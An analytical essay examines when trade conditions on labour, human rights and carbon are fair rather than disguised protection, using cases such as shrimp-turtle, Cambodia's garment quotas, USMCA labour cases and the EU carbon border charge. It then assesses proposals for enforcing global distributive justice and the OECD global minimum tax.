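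Simple conditions for recognition about how a state came to exist have lasted better than demands about how its rulers govern. States can refuse to recognise conquest with little effort, and nothing that happens inside the territory makes the condition harder to judge. Governments that want domestic reform can do more with benefits that a group controls, such as membership. Kosovo applied to join the Council of Europe in 2022, and the Council's assembly recommended admitting it in 2024. Several governments, including France and Germany, held back because Kosovo had not set up the association of Serb-majority municipalities that it promised in 2013. They had recognised Kosovo in 2008, and membership was one of the few things they still had to offer.

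## Can labour, rights and environmental rules be tied to trade fairly?

A government that keeps out foreign steel or shirts usually helps a domestic industry, whatever reason it gives, whereas France and Germany gain nothing commercially by keeping Kosovo out of the Council of Europe. This is why Bhagwati and many poorer countries suspect that protectionists hide behind labour and environmental conditions, and fear that these conditions will hurt poor workers. Trade judges have had to decide whether import bans are genuine or disguised protection, and several decades of labour clauses provide some evidence of their effect on workers.

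### What trade law forbids and excuses

GATT, the older trade agreement that is now part of WTO law, forbids most of the ways a government could impose labour, rights or environmental conditions on trade. A member must treat all other members' goods alike, and it may not favour its own goods over imports, charge tariffs above the ceilings it has promised, or ban imports.

Article XX lets a government break these rules to protect public morals, or where necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. A government may also break them to conserve exhaustible natural resources, if it restricts its own producers or consumers as well. The article's opening paragraph, which lawyers call the chapeau, also bars the government from discriminating arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, and from using an exception as a disguised restriction on trade.

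The only labour exception in Article XX is for goods made by prisoners. A government that wanted to ban goods from dangerous factories would probably have to argue that the ban protects public morals. WTO judges accepted that argument for the EU's ban on seal products, but they have never settled whether it covers foreign working conditions. A panel rejected the argument when the United States used it to defend parts of the Inflation Reduction Act, as *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (Zhou, 2026) describes.

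Among other things, Article XXI, the security exception, lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security in time of war or another emergency in international relations. It has no chapeau requiring governments to be even-handed, which makes it tempting to invoke for other purposes. The United States argues that each government judges its own security, but a 2019 panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that judges may check whether an emergency exists. The 2022 panels on American steel and aluminium duties rejected the security defence because they found no such emergency. The EU has a much better claim against Russia, to which it says it has "effectively suspended" its trade obligations since the invasion of Ukraine (EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026)).

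Governments can avoid many of these limits by attaching conditions to trade access they were not obliged to grant. Rich countries may charge developing countries lower tariffs than everyone else and require something in return, as long as the criteria are open. The EU once gave extra tariff cuts to twelve countries fighting the drug trade, including Pakistan, and India complained. In 2004 the judges ruled that a donor may favour some developing countries over others only by objective standards that any country with the same need could meet. The EU then replaced its closed list with a scheme for any economically vulnerable country that ratifies and applies a set of conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good government.

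### Shrimp and sea turtles

Shrimp nets drown sea turtles unless they have a trapdoor that lets turtles escape. The United States required its own trawlers to fit one, and from 1996 it banned shrimp from any country that did not require the same. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that turtles are an exhaustible resource and that the ban served to conserve them, but it found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. *The WTO Appellate Body In Shrimp/Turtle* describes the American standard as rigid, because officials ignored exporting countries' other conservation measures. US officials also turned away shrimp caught with the trapdoor if the exporting country lacked certification. Caribbean countries had three years to adapt and a negotiated regional treaty, while the Asian countries had four months and no serious negotiations.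 Governments that failed to get a certificate received no hearing, no written reasons and no appeal.

The judges stressed that they had not forbidden such measures. They wrote that members clearly "can and should" protect turtles, and the WTO reprints the passage in its handbook.

The United States kept the ban but changed how it worked. It now accepted any programme as effective as the American one, and let in shrimp from uncertified countries if the nets had trapdoors for turtles to escape. It also gave reasons for refusals, offered technical help and began talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia argued that the United States could not impose the ban until the countries had signed an agreement. In 2001 the Appellate Body ruled that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement, because that requirement would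 have given every other country a veto.

Both environmentalists and free traders can find support in these rulings. A state may use access to its market to change how another state's fishermen work, even without that state's consent, so such linkage is not always illegal. But the importing state must require a result rather than a copy of its own law, and it must hear the affected countries before it shuts them out.

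The EU has since lost cases on the same distinction. It stopped counting fuel made from palm oil towards its renewable energy targets, because farmers often clear forest to grow the palms. Malaysia and Indonesia challenged the rule, and the panels accepted its aim but faulted how the EU had administered it. The European Commission adopted amendments in April 2026, but the European Parliament objected in July, so they will not take effect as planned. A panel can identify the unfair part of a rule, but a legislature that supports the rule may still refuse to fix it.

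### Human rights clauses in trade agreements

The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton provided the best-known evidence that human rights conditions in trade agreements work. She studied 177 states from 1972 to 2002 and distinguished agreements that only mention human rights from those that let members withdraw benefits over violations. States in agreements with penalties tended to repress their citizens less afterwards. Agreements without penalties, and human rights treaties themselves, made no consistent difference.

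In her later book, *Forced to Be Good*, Hafner-Burton argued that American and European politicians had put these clauses into agreements largely for their own political reasons, which sometimes included pleasing protectionists. If she is right about that and about the clauses' effect, a selfish motive doesn't prevent a good result. But Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt pointed out in 2013 that governments choose their trading partners. When the two researchers compared countries that had been similar beforehand, most of the effect disappeared. Hafner-Burton's statistical case is therefore unproven, though their finding doesn't show that penalties never work.

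Céline Carrère, Marcelo Olarreaga and Damian Raess tested more directly whether labour clauses are protectionist. If they were, exports from poor countries should fall after those countries sign. On average the clauses did not change trade, but exports from low-income countries to rich partners rose, mainly where the agreement also provided for cooperation on labour. This weakens the claim that labour clauses are generally protectionist. It does not show what happens when governments invoke the clauses, since a clause that nobody invokes can hardly restrict trade.

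### Cambodia's quota bonus

In the 1990s the United States used quotas to limit clothing imports from most poor countries. Under a 1999 agreement, it offered to raise Cambodia's quota by up to 14 per cent a year, and later 18 per cent, if factories substantially complied with Cambodian labour law and international standards. If they failed to comply, Cambodia would lose only the increase.

The ILO, the UN's labour agency, sent inspectors, and the Cambodian government gave export licences only to factories that let them in. The ILO published its findings and named factories that had not fixed the problems it found. The United States awarded quota increases of 9 to 14 per cent a year. Garment employment rose from about 80,000 in 1998 to roughly 270,000 in 2004, and inspectors reported better payment of wages and less forced overtime.

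Cambodia would have gained some of these jobs anyway, because American quotas also held back its Chinese competitors. Progress on unions was weaker, and gunmen killed the union leader Chea Vichea in January 2004. But the agreement is the best case against the main objection to linkage, that it is disguised protectionism. It let more Cambodian clothes into the United States when working conditions in Cambodia improved, which an American manufacturer seeking protection is unlikely to have wanted.

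WTO members abolished the clothing quotas in January 2005, which ended the bonus. The inspections continued, but in 2006 the programme stopped naming factories. The economist Drusilla Brown and colleagues found that improvement then slowed, though factories did not lose all their gains. Publicity apparently accounted for part of the improvement, which supports Chayes and Chayes, but it had more effect on factories whose foreign buyers worried about their reputations.

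### Rapid-response labour cases in Mexico

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in July 2020 included a labour procedure aimed at individual factories. For decades, many Mexican unions had signed contracts that workers had never seen, and Mexico had just reformed its labour law to require secret votes.

Anyone, including a union, can complain that a factory is denying workers the right to organise or bargain. American officials have 30 days to examine the complaint before asking Mexico to investigate. Meanwhile they can hold open the customs accounts on the factory's goods, so that a later penalty can also apply to goods already shipped. If the two governments can't agree on a remedy, a panel decides. The United States can then withdraw the factory's tariff benefits and, for repeated offences, bar its goods from entry.

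At General Motors' plant in Silao, one of the first cases, workers voted out their old contract in 2021. The next year they chose an independent union and won a pay rise of 8.5 per cent. In another case, a trucking firm that moved Hyundai products across the border dismissed drivers for union activity. According to Rethink Trade, an advocacy group that helped bring the complaint in June 2025, the drivers won reinstatement and back pay under a plan announced in February 2026. The case took eight months from complaint to plan, compared with seven years for the WTO dispute over meat labels.

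Under the USMCA's Rapid Response Mechanism, the United States opened two cases in 2021, four in 2022, twelve in 2023, thirteen in 2024 and six by August 2025, according to Opportimes' *The United States increases surveillance of labor reform in Mexico* (2025). Those add up to 37, while HR Policy Global's *USMCA's Rapid Response Mechanism Hits 38 Cases, 6 under Trump 2.0* (2025) gives a total of 38. Most ended with a remedy at the factory. Mexico won the first panel case, over the San Martín mine, in 2024 because the panel held that the procedure did not cover a dispute that began with a strike in 2007 under the old law. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced its second panel victory, at the Camino Rojo mine, where the complaint included violence against workers by drug traffickers. In June it opened a case against Newmont's Peñasquito mine.

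The procedure has reached only a few dozen workplaces in Mexico, which has more than 5,000 export factories. Benjamin Davis of the American steelworkers' union, quoted in the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins*, thinks it has "not actually changed the reality" for Mexican workers generally. Some workers have ended up worse off, including those at VU Manufacturing, a car-parts maker in Piedras Negras, who lost their jobs when it closed in 2023 after two cases.

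Bhagwati's complaint about one-sided standards also applies to the USMCA's labour mechanism. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) says that the United States and Canada are not subject to it. Mexico may in fact complain about an American workplace, but only if that workplace is already under an enforced order from the American labour board, so in practice the mechanism applies only to Mexico. It also excludes farms, where many of the worst-paid workers are. Of the 31 cases under President Biden, 17 concerned the car industry, in which American unions compete most directly with Mexican plants. But that is also Mexico's largest export industry, so the pattern alone doesn't prove bias.

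The U.S. Department of Labor's *Labor Rights USMCA Cases* openly presents the procedure as a way to stop Mexico from holding down wages at American workers' expense. That aim is protectionist in one sense, since higher Mexican labour costs help American factories. But the Mexican drivers also wanted their jobs and back pay, and their union asked for the case. A condition can serve a competitor and still be fair if it enforces rights that the exporting country's law already grants.

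### When the EU withdraws preferences

The EU lets the poorest countries export most goods to it duty-free. It can withdraw this access for serious abuses but has rarely done so.

| Country | Reason for withdrawal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, 1997 | Forced labour | Restored in 2013, after the army had begun to share power |
| Belarus, 2007 | Restrictions on trade unions | Not restored; unions later faced harsher repression |
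| Sri Lanka, 2010 | Failure to apply human rights treaties | Restored in 2017, after voters had removed the president |
| Cambodia, 2020 (partial) | Repression of the opposition, media and unions | The opposition party stayed banned |

None of these governments gave way soon after losing its preferences. The cases resemble those of Slovakia and Hungary, where the reward mattered mainly to the next government. They may understate the policy's effect, though, because they leave out governments that reformed under threat of losing their preferences.

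The cost to workers is harder to establish than either side admits. Sri Lanka's clothing exports rose from about $3.4 billion in 2010 to $4.9 billion in 2014, so the industry did not collapse, though it might have grown faster otherwise. In Cambodia, the EU tried to limit the harm by restoring duties on only about a fifth of its imports from the country, including travel bags, sugar and some clothes. The pandemic closed factories the same year, so nobody can say with confidence which job losses the duties caused. American imports from Cambodia more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, which gave workers other jobs and the government a reason not to yield.

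A trade penalty is hardest to defend when it falls on people who have no way to meet its terms. Cambodia has had trade access tied both to factory conditions and to political rights. Garment workers and their employers could do something to improve factory conditions, but they could not reinstate a banned political party. Bangladesh's dismissed child workers were in a similar position, because they could satisfy a foreign senator only by losing their wages.

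### How the EU's carbon border charge works

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) began imposing costs on imports in January 2026. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. European factories already need a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, but the EU has given heavy industry many of its permits free to help it compete with foreign firms. The EU will phase out the free permits by 2034 and phase in the charge on imports at the same pace.

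Eurometal's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* explains how the EU calculates its carbon border charge (CBAM). The importer pays the EU's carbon price on the emissions from making the product, minus an allowance that matches European producers' free permits. Any carbon price the producer paid at home is deducted from the charge. The EU's price follows its permit auctions and was €75.36 a ton for the first quarter of 2026.

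Suppose making a ton of steel emits 2 tons of carbon dioxide, and the benchmark for free permits is 1.4 tons. In 2026 the allowance is 97.5 per cent of the benchmark, or 1.365 tons, so the importer pays on the remaining 0.635 tons. At €75 a ton of carbon dioxide, that is about €48. In 2034 there is no allowance, so the importer pays on all 2 tons, or €150. If the steelmaker has paid a carbon price of €10 a ton at home, the importer deducts €20 and pays €130.

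An importer without verified figures must use a default value for the exporting country, which can be far higher than the producer's real emissions. At default values in early 2026, the charge on a ton of hot-rolled steel was €254 from India, €148 from Algeria, €101 from Turkey and €94 from Vietnam, according to Fastmarkets' *European Commission publishes first CBAM certificate price*. A producer can avoid the default by having its real emissions verified, just as shrimpers could eventually prove that they used trapdoors. But verification costs money, and *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) estimates that for Chinese flat steel in 2026 the default may be cheaper for anyone exporting less than 550 tons a year. Small exporters may therefore pay for more emissions than they produce.

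### Who objects to the charge

Russia filed the first formal WTO complaint in May 2025. It says the charge discriminates by origin and exceeds the EU's tariff ceilings, and that the free permits are an illegal export subsidy. The EU refused to hold talks because of the war in Ukraine and blocked Russia's first request for a panel in July 2026. A defendant can block a panel only once, and members set it up on 25 September. EFE's *La OMC crea un panel para dirimir la disputa UE-Rusia* notes that the case could stall on appeal, because the United States refused at the same meeting, for the hundredth time, to fill the Appellate Body.

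Many countries that have no sympathy for Russia's war share some of its objections, and India has joined the case as a third party. Down To Earth's *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* emphasises the principle in UN climate law that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities". Rich countries caused most past emissions, yet Indian steel pays the same price per ton of carbon as Korean steel. Defenders of the charge answer that exempting poor countries would move dirty steelmaking there. That is a good reason to charge them, but it doesn't justify the EU keeping the money. The Montreal Protocol paid poorer countries to comply, whereas the EU collects the charge on their exports and has set aside none of the revenue for them.

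A more technical objection concerns countries that cut emissions by regulation instead of a carbon price. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, by the trade lawyer Petros Mavroidis and the economist David Tarr, reads the turtle rulings as requiring importers to accept other regulatory routes to the same goal. The EU deducts only carbon prices from its charge, but it can reply that regulation that cuts a factory's emissions also cuts the charge, provided the factory has verified figures. This seems reasonable, and it makes cheap verification important to the charge's legality as well as its fairness.

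Mavroidis and Tarr want a stronger measure, a climate club that would put a surcharge of up to 10 per cent on nearly all imports from non-members. They believe Article XX would allow it but admit it raises unsettled questions. The turtle ban covered shrimp because shrimp nets killed turtles. A surcharge on a non-member's shirts has a much weaker connection to carbon, so the club's legal position looks weaker than the border charge's, even though it would give countries a greater incentive to join.

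On 1 December 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) to 417 more products, made largely of steel or aluminium, from 2028. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* gives the criteria: carbon costs must be at least 5 per cent of a product's cost, its production must emit at least 150,000 tons, and imports must hold at least a tenth of the EU market. The import criterion makes sense if the aim is to stop production from moving abroad, but it would also serve a protectionist aim. The agreement allows temporary exemptions when the charge seriously harms the EU's own market, but not when it harms a poor exporter. The United States obtained a promise from the Commission in August 2025 to work on extra flexibility for smaller American firms.

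### Have trading partners adopted carbon prices?

The EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) gives foreign governments a reason to tax carbon themselves, because they then keep the money. To stop them from taxing only exports to Europe, the EU deducts a foreign carbon price only if it also applies to goods sold domestically. The deduction is based on what the producer paid after free permits and refunds, according to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*.

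Turkey is the clearest case of a partner responding. It had collected emissions reports since the 2010s without charging for emissions, then passed a climate law in July 2025 and issued binding rules for a carbon market in August 2026. Hergüner Bilgen Üçer's *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026) explains that plants emitting more than 50,000 tons a year will have to trade permits. Turkey sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, so the EU's carbon border charge very probably hastened these changes, though Turkey also wants closer ties with Europe.

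Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. China opened its national carbon market in 2021, after years of preparation and before the EU charge existed. The charge may have contributed to China's decision to extend the market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, but China gives out so many free permits that Neder expects the deductions from the charge to be very small. Britain and the EU agreed in November 2026 to link their carbon markets so that each can exempt the other's goods, but Britain already had a carbon price.

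Producers can also respond without cutting emissions. Neder estimates that Chinese exporters would owe €1.385 billion a year by 2034 if their goods had average emissions, but only €303 million if China sent Europe its cleanest products and sold the rest elsewhere. This would not be difficult, because only 0.8 per cent of China's flat steel goes to the EU under the charge. The first payments for certificates are due in 2027, so it is too early to know how many governments will act once importers start paying.

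### Telling a fair condition from disguised protection

| Scheme | Binds the importer's own firms? | Who decides on a breach? | Help or reward for complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| American shrimp ban, 1996–98 | Yes | American officials, without a hearing | Mostly for Caribbean countries |
| Revised shrimp ban | Yes | American officials, with reasons; WTO review | Technical help for all |
| Cambodia's quota bonus | No | The United States, using ILO inspections | Larger quota |
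| Mexican labour cases | Hardly | Both governments, then a panel | American money for Mexico's labour reform |
| EU preference withdrawals | Partly | The EU | Duty-free access |
| EU carbon border charge | Yes | Verifiers and the EU; a WTO panel is reviewing the rules | Deduction for carbon prices, no dedicated funds |

Open criteria and a fair hearing do most to expose protectionism, because a government must then explain why it refused a shipment that met its own standard. The 1996 shrimp ban had neither. Applying the rule to the importer's own firms is a further safeguard, since domestic industry will resist standards it can't meet. But Cambodia's trade bonus lacked that safeguard and still helped workers more than the EU's withdrawals of trade access, so equal treatment of domestic and foreign firms isn't essential when meeting the condition brings extra trade.

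Whether a trade condition helps or hurts the poor depends largely on the assistance and rewards that come with it. Inspectors, schools and cleaner furnaces let people meet a standard without losing their income, and a reward gives their government a reason to accept the standard. An importer's willingness to help is also evidence of its motives, because a protectionist would not want to pay to help foreign competitors qualify.

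However, an importer can reward good conduct with better market access only if it still has trade barriers to lower. The EU already admits nearly everything from the poorest countries duty-free, so it has little more access to offer them and can only threaten to withdraw some. It could still offer them money, and revenue from the carbon charge would be an obvious source.

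## Could exclusion enforce rules on global distribution?

The Montreal Protocol's fund paid poor countries to meet a standard that others wanted. Some philosophers argue instead for a rule requiring rich countries to pay because the world's wealth is unequally divided. Governments that owed the money would gain little from paying, so most would need a strong reason to comply. Philosophers disagree about whether justice requires such payments, and one side's argument depends partly on a claim about enforcement.

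### Does justice need a world government?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel made that claim in a 2005 essay, later published in Spanish as *El problema de la justicia global* (Nagel, 2015). He starts from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that people can achieve justice only under a sovereign. A fair system of taxes or property needs millions of people to act together over many years. It makes sense for people to do their part only if they have some assurance that others will do theirs, and a few cheats can wreck the system even if most people want to be fair. Nagel believes that only a central authority with a monopoly of force can give this assurance, and no such authority governs the world.

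His second argument would apply even if states always kept their promises to one another. A state makes laws in its citizens' name and compels them to obey, so in his view it owes them a justification for large inequalities among them. People in different states don't have that relationship, so on this view it isn't in itself unjust that a nurse in Switzerland earns many times as much as a nurse in Mali. Cosmopolitans disagree because they think that being born in a poor country is as arbitrary as being born into a poor family, and that justice requires equal concern for everyone.

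Nagel still thinks well-off people must help those who face starvation or preventable disease, wherever they live. But this humanitarian duty depends on how badly off the poor are, not on how much richer others are, so it ends once nobody is desperate.

In *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* ("Is there no justice outside the state?", 2006), Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that some international bodies already create demands that go beyond humanitarian help but fall short of full equality. Members of the World Trade Organization can't pick which of its main agreements to accept, and leaving is not a realistic option for most of them, so its rules govern their citizens much as a law would. They conclude that those who make the rules must take account of everyone the rules bind, which might affect, for instance, how quickly a poor country has to open its markets.

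The WTO's founding treaty allows any member to leave on six months' notice, but none did so in its first thirty years. Even the United States, which threatened to leave the WTO's predecessor in the 1950s (Howse 2026, *The World Trade Organization After Trump*), stayed in. This fits Cohen and Sabel's claim. But the American tariffs of 2025 showed that a strong member can break the main rules without leaving, so the WTO binds weak members much more tightly than strong ones.

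Exclusion could answer Nagel's first argument but not his second. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave one another enough assurance to phase out CFCs without a world government, although cheap substitutes helped. The second argument would remain unanswered because states don't govern a single people just by taxing one another's exports. However, a rule against extreme poverty doesn't depend on answering it, since the humanitarian duty Nagel accepts supports such a rule. The remaining question is whether states could enforce one.

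### Pogge's dividend on natural resources

The philosopher Thomas Pogge has made the most detailed proposal. He thinks rich countries are harming the poor, not just failing to help them. In *Eradicating Systemic Poverty*, he imagines that we discover very poor people on Venus. Ignoring them would be wrong, but we would not be causing their misery. He argues that the poor on Earth are different because they live under rules of trade, lending and property that rich states control, and because rich people use most of the planet's resources without compensating those who get almost none. Readers who reject this argument can still support his reforms as a way of helping the poor, as *Human Rights and Positive Duties* (2005) points out.

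Pogge would leave each government in control of its natural resources but require it to pay a small share of the value of what it extracts. He calls this the Global Resources Dividend because he thinks the poor own a stake in the planet. In *A Global Resources Dividend* (Pogge, 1999), he suggested starting with 1 per cent of world income, then about $300 billion a year. A charge of $2 on each barrel of oil would have raised a sixth of that.

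The money would go to meeting basic needs. Countries that are poorer on average would get more, as would governments that succeed in reducing poverty. Pogge would not give a country extra money simply because it has more poor people, since its rulers would then gain from keeping them poor. Where rulers would steal the money, he would pay the poor directly or work through aid organisations.

He accepts that the dividend needs penalties but thinks countries can impose them without a world government. Suppose an oil exporter pumps 1 million barrels a day and sells $40 billion of goods abroad each year. At $2 a barrel it owes $730 million a year, and it refuses to pay. The agency running the scheme reports this, and all other countries must then put duties on the exporter's goods until they have raised enough to cover the debt and the cost of collecting it. If collection costs $70 million, they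 need $800 million, so they charge a 2 per cent duty.

Customers who can buy the same oil elsewhere will not pay more for it, so the exporter has to absorb the duty. Refusing to pay then costs it $800 million, compared with $730 million for paying, and the poor get their money either way. But if the country sells something scarce, its customers may absorb half the duty. Refusing would then cost it only about $400 million, so it would do better not to pay. The duty also fails if one large buyer ignores the scheme, because the exporter can send its oil there.

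A country that refuses to pay keeps its trade but faces duties of roughly the same size as its debt. Pogge therefore overstates the pressure on countries when he argues that, because most export and import between 10 and 50 per cent of their national income, none would shut down its trade to avoid a charge of about 1 per cent.

Governments would also have little reason to collect the duties. Members of Nordhaus's climate club keep the revenue from their tariffs, but Pogge's enforcers would pass it on, keeping only enough to cover their costs. Their own consumers would also pay part of the duty. Each government would therefore prefer to leave collection to the others.

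Strong states would be the hardest to hold to such rules. Pogge concedes that the scheme could work only as long as the United States and the European Union kept paying and helped to enforce it. In 2024, 1 per cent of American national income was about $290 billion, and the country exported about $2.1 trillion of goods. If the United States owed that share and refused to pay, all its customers would have to agree on a duty of about 14 per cent to collect the money, and keep it in place despite American retaliation. In 2025, few governments were willing to retaliate even over American tariffs on their own exports.

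Pogge still hopes that moral conviction will persuade rich states to join, as it persuaded Britain to suppress the Atlantic slave trade at its own expense in the nineteenth century. Britain used its navy to stop slave ships, so the example shows that a strong state can act on a moral cause, but not that trade penalties would work. Pogge also argues that people give more readily when they know others must give too, and that one decision to join a scheme is easier to sustain than a fight over aid every year. The American government's closure of its main aid agency in 2025 suggests he is right that aid is fragile, but a government willing to do that could also stop paying a dividend.

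*Thomas Pogge's Global Resources Dividend* (2005), by the political theorist Tim Hayward, reports the objection that the dividend's effects are hard to predict and could even work against poverty relief. One danger is that poor countries that import fuel would pay more for it. Pogge's figures largely answer this concern. He expected the oil charge to add about 5 cents to a gallon of fuel, so someone who used 50 gallons a year would pay $2.50 more, while $300 billion would provide about $250 for each person in the poorest fifth of humanity. But this holds only if the money reaches them, and people under the most corrupt governments would be the most likely to pay the higher price and get nothing.

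### Rulers who sell their country's oil and borrow in its name

A dividend would do little for people whose rulers keep most of the country's income. Pogge traces part of this problem to two international practices. Under what he calls the resource privilege, whoever holds power in a country, even after a violent coup, can sell its oil and minerals to foreigners, who become the legal owners. The borrowing privilege lets the same rulers take out loans that later governments must repay. Together, these privileges make coups more profitable and give dictators money for soldiers.

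In *World Poverty and Human Rights*, Pogge suggests that a fragile democracy could weaken the borrowing privilege on its own by amending its constitution to say it will not repay loans made to anyone who seizes power illegally. Banks would then hesitate to lend to a military government, because a later elected one might refuse to pay them back. As with the Financial Action Task Force's lists, lenders would impose the penalty to protect themselves, so other states would not have to act. The plan would do less to deter foreign governments that lend to gain influence, since they might not care much about repayment.

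The resource privilege is harder to remove. An oil buyer pays and takes delivery at once, so a later government's refusal to honour the sale is much less of a threat. The buyer is at risk only if courts or customs officers in other countries treat the oil as stolen.

The American philosopher Leif Wenar proposes that importing countries ban resource purchases from the least accountable governments, using independent ratings of political freedom to identify them. He argues that a country's resources belong to its people, as the two main UN human rights covenants of 1966 suggest, and that rulers who sell them without any accountability to the people are selling stolen goods.

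A ban by one country may only change who buys the oil, so Wenar adds a tariff on countries that keep buying. The Carnegie Council gives his example of Sudan under Omar al-Bashir. If China bought $2 billion of Sudanese oil, the United States would impose $2 billion of tariffs on Chinese goods. It would hold the money in a "Clean Hands Trust" for the Sudanese people until they had a minimally decent government. The United States imported about $340 billion of Chinese goods in 2008, so the tariff would have averaged about 0.6 per cent, which American shoppers and Chinese exporters would hardly have noticed. The oil company that bought the oil would have paid nothing extra unless the Chinese government made it pay.

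Importing states already decide whose resources their citizens may buy, but not consistently. For years American law barred companies from buying Bashir's oil but let them buy oil from Equatorial Guinea, which President Teodoro Obiang has ruled since a 1979 coup. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States quickly banned Russian oil, gas and coal, while the European Union, which depended on them much more, was still divided that June, according to *Russia's Blood Fossil Fuels* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2022). The EU later stopped most imports of Russian oil, and Russia sold more to India and China instead.

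In August 2025 the United States put an extra 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. The tariff resembled Wenar's, but the US Treasury kept the money, and China faced no such tariff although it bought even more Russian oil. India was still buying the oil at the end of the year, which suggests that even a penalty much larger than Wenar's may not stop a country from buying cheap fuel.

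The expected benefits are uncertain too. Countries that rely on resource exports tend to have more child malnutrition and smaller health and education budgets, according to an introduction to a debate on Cato Unbound. These are only correlations, and the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil had not generally made countries more authoritarian. If they are right, a boycott would do less for democracy than Wenar hopes. But his claim that importers should not buy stolen goods doesn't depend on the boycott's results.

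### Sharing the cost of better working conditions

Christian Barry and Sanjay Reddy proposed a gentler form of exclusion in *International Trade and Labor Standards* (2008). Only countries that improved working conditions would receive extra access to foreign markets. An international body would apply published rules, the standards would allow for each country's income, and no country would have to join. Rich countries would bear part of the cost.

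Suppose a factory sells a shirt for $5.00 and the importer pays a 16 per cent tariff, for a total of $5.80. Making the factory safe adds 30 cents to the factory's price. If nothing else changed, the importer would pay about $6.15 and might buy from another country, in which case the workers would lose their jobs. If the importing country cut its tariff to 9 per cent, the importer would pay $5.78. The factory would keep its customer, and the importing government would collect about 32 cents less on each shirt.

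Like Cambodia's quota bonus, Barry and Reddy's plan largely escapes Bhagwati's charge of protectionism, but this also weakens it politically. American unions and manufacturers have supported labour standards for foreign factories partly because the standards raise their competitors' costs, so they would have much less reason to support this plan. Where tariffs are already zero, the rich countries would have to pay their share in cash.

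### How the global minimum tax works

Governments have adopted one distributive rule that largely enforces itself, although it concerns company taxes, not aid. A multinational can reduce its tax bill by recording profits in a country that hardly taxes them, for example by letting a subsidiary there own its brand name and charge its other subsidiaries for using it. Countries then compete to offer lower rates. In October 2021, 136 countries and territories agreed on a minimum rate of 15 per cent for multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. They negotiated the rule, known as Pillar Two, through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

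Suppose a French group earns $100 million through a subsidiary on an island that taxes profits at 5 per cent. (The real rules exempt some profit where a company has staff and buildings, which this example ignores.) The group pays the island $5 million, which is $10 million less than the minimum. RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* gives the order in which countries may collect the missing tax:

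1. The island may collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, France may collect the $10 million from the parent company.
3. If France doesn't either, other countries where the group operates may collect it, dividing it according to how many staff and physical assets the group has in each. If Germany had 60 per cent and Japan 40 per cent, they would collect $6 million and $4 million.

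| Countries applying the rules | Island collects | France collects | Germany and Japan collect | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5m | $0 | $0 | $5m |
| Germany and Japan | $5m | $0 | $10m | $15m |
| France, Germany and Japan | $5m | $10m | $0 | $15m |
| All four | $15m | $0 | $0 | $15m |

Once Germany and Japan apply the rules, the group pays $15 million whatever the island does. The low rate no longer attracts the group, and the island does better by collecting the extra $10 million itself. Germany and Japan also gain by enforcing the rules, because they keep whatever they collect. They don't have to make a sacrifice or wait for a ruling that the island has broken a promise.

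The tax is closer to a border adjustment than to exclusion, since the island keeps all its trade and France collects the tax the island didn't. But the third step works only because the group wants to keep doing business in Germany and Japan, so the pressure still comes from access to large markets.

Low-tax countries have responded much as the example predicts. Bermuda, which previously had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15 per cent for large groups in 2025. Ireland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates adopted top-up taxes. But a minimum tax rate is easier to enforce than a ban on government support for companies, so a government can still collect the tax and return much of it in other ways. Vietnam set up a fund to support investors when it adopted its top-up tax, and the rules now allow some tax incentives linked to real business activity.

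### The American exemption

The Biden administration promoted the minimum tax, but Congress never passed the laws to apply it. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. American officials objected most to the third step, which would have let foreign governments tax an American group if its profits at home were taxed too little.

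That May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on companies and investors from countries that applied the third step, by 5 percentage points a year up to 20 points. On 28 June the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, announced an understanding that would exempt groups with American parent companies. The US Treasury had asked Congress to drop the increase, and the law that Trump signed on 4 July didn't include it.

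The other governments put the understanding into effect on 5 January 2026, when the 147 members of the OECD-led negotiating group agreed on a "side-by-side" system. The system rests on the view that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits adequately (Mayer Brown, *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors*, 2026). The second and third steps no longer apply to groups with American parents for financial years starting in 2026, and countries that had adopted the rules promised to implement the change (EY, 2026). The first step remains, so the island may still tax an American group's subsidiary.

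In *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package for global minimum tax agreed*, Göbel and Behrens describe the exemption as recognising states whose systems have comparable minimum taxes. Other countries could therefore qualify in principle, but RSM notes that only the United States did at the time of the agreement. The members also plan to review the arrangement.

The American system is looser than the global minimum tax it operates alongside, because it combines a group's profits from different countries. Suppose an American group earns $100 million on the island, taxed at 5 per cent, and $100 million in Germany, taxed at 30 per cent. It pays an average of 17.5 per cent on these profits, so the American minimum tax on foreign income would normally collect nothing more. Neither Germany nor Japan may now collect the $10 million needed to bring the tax on the island profits up to 15 per cent.

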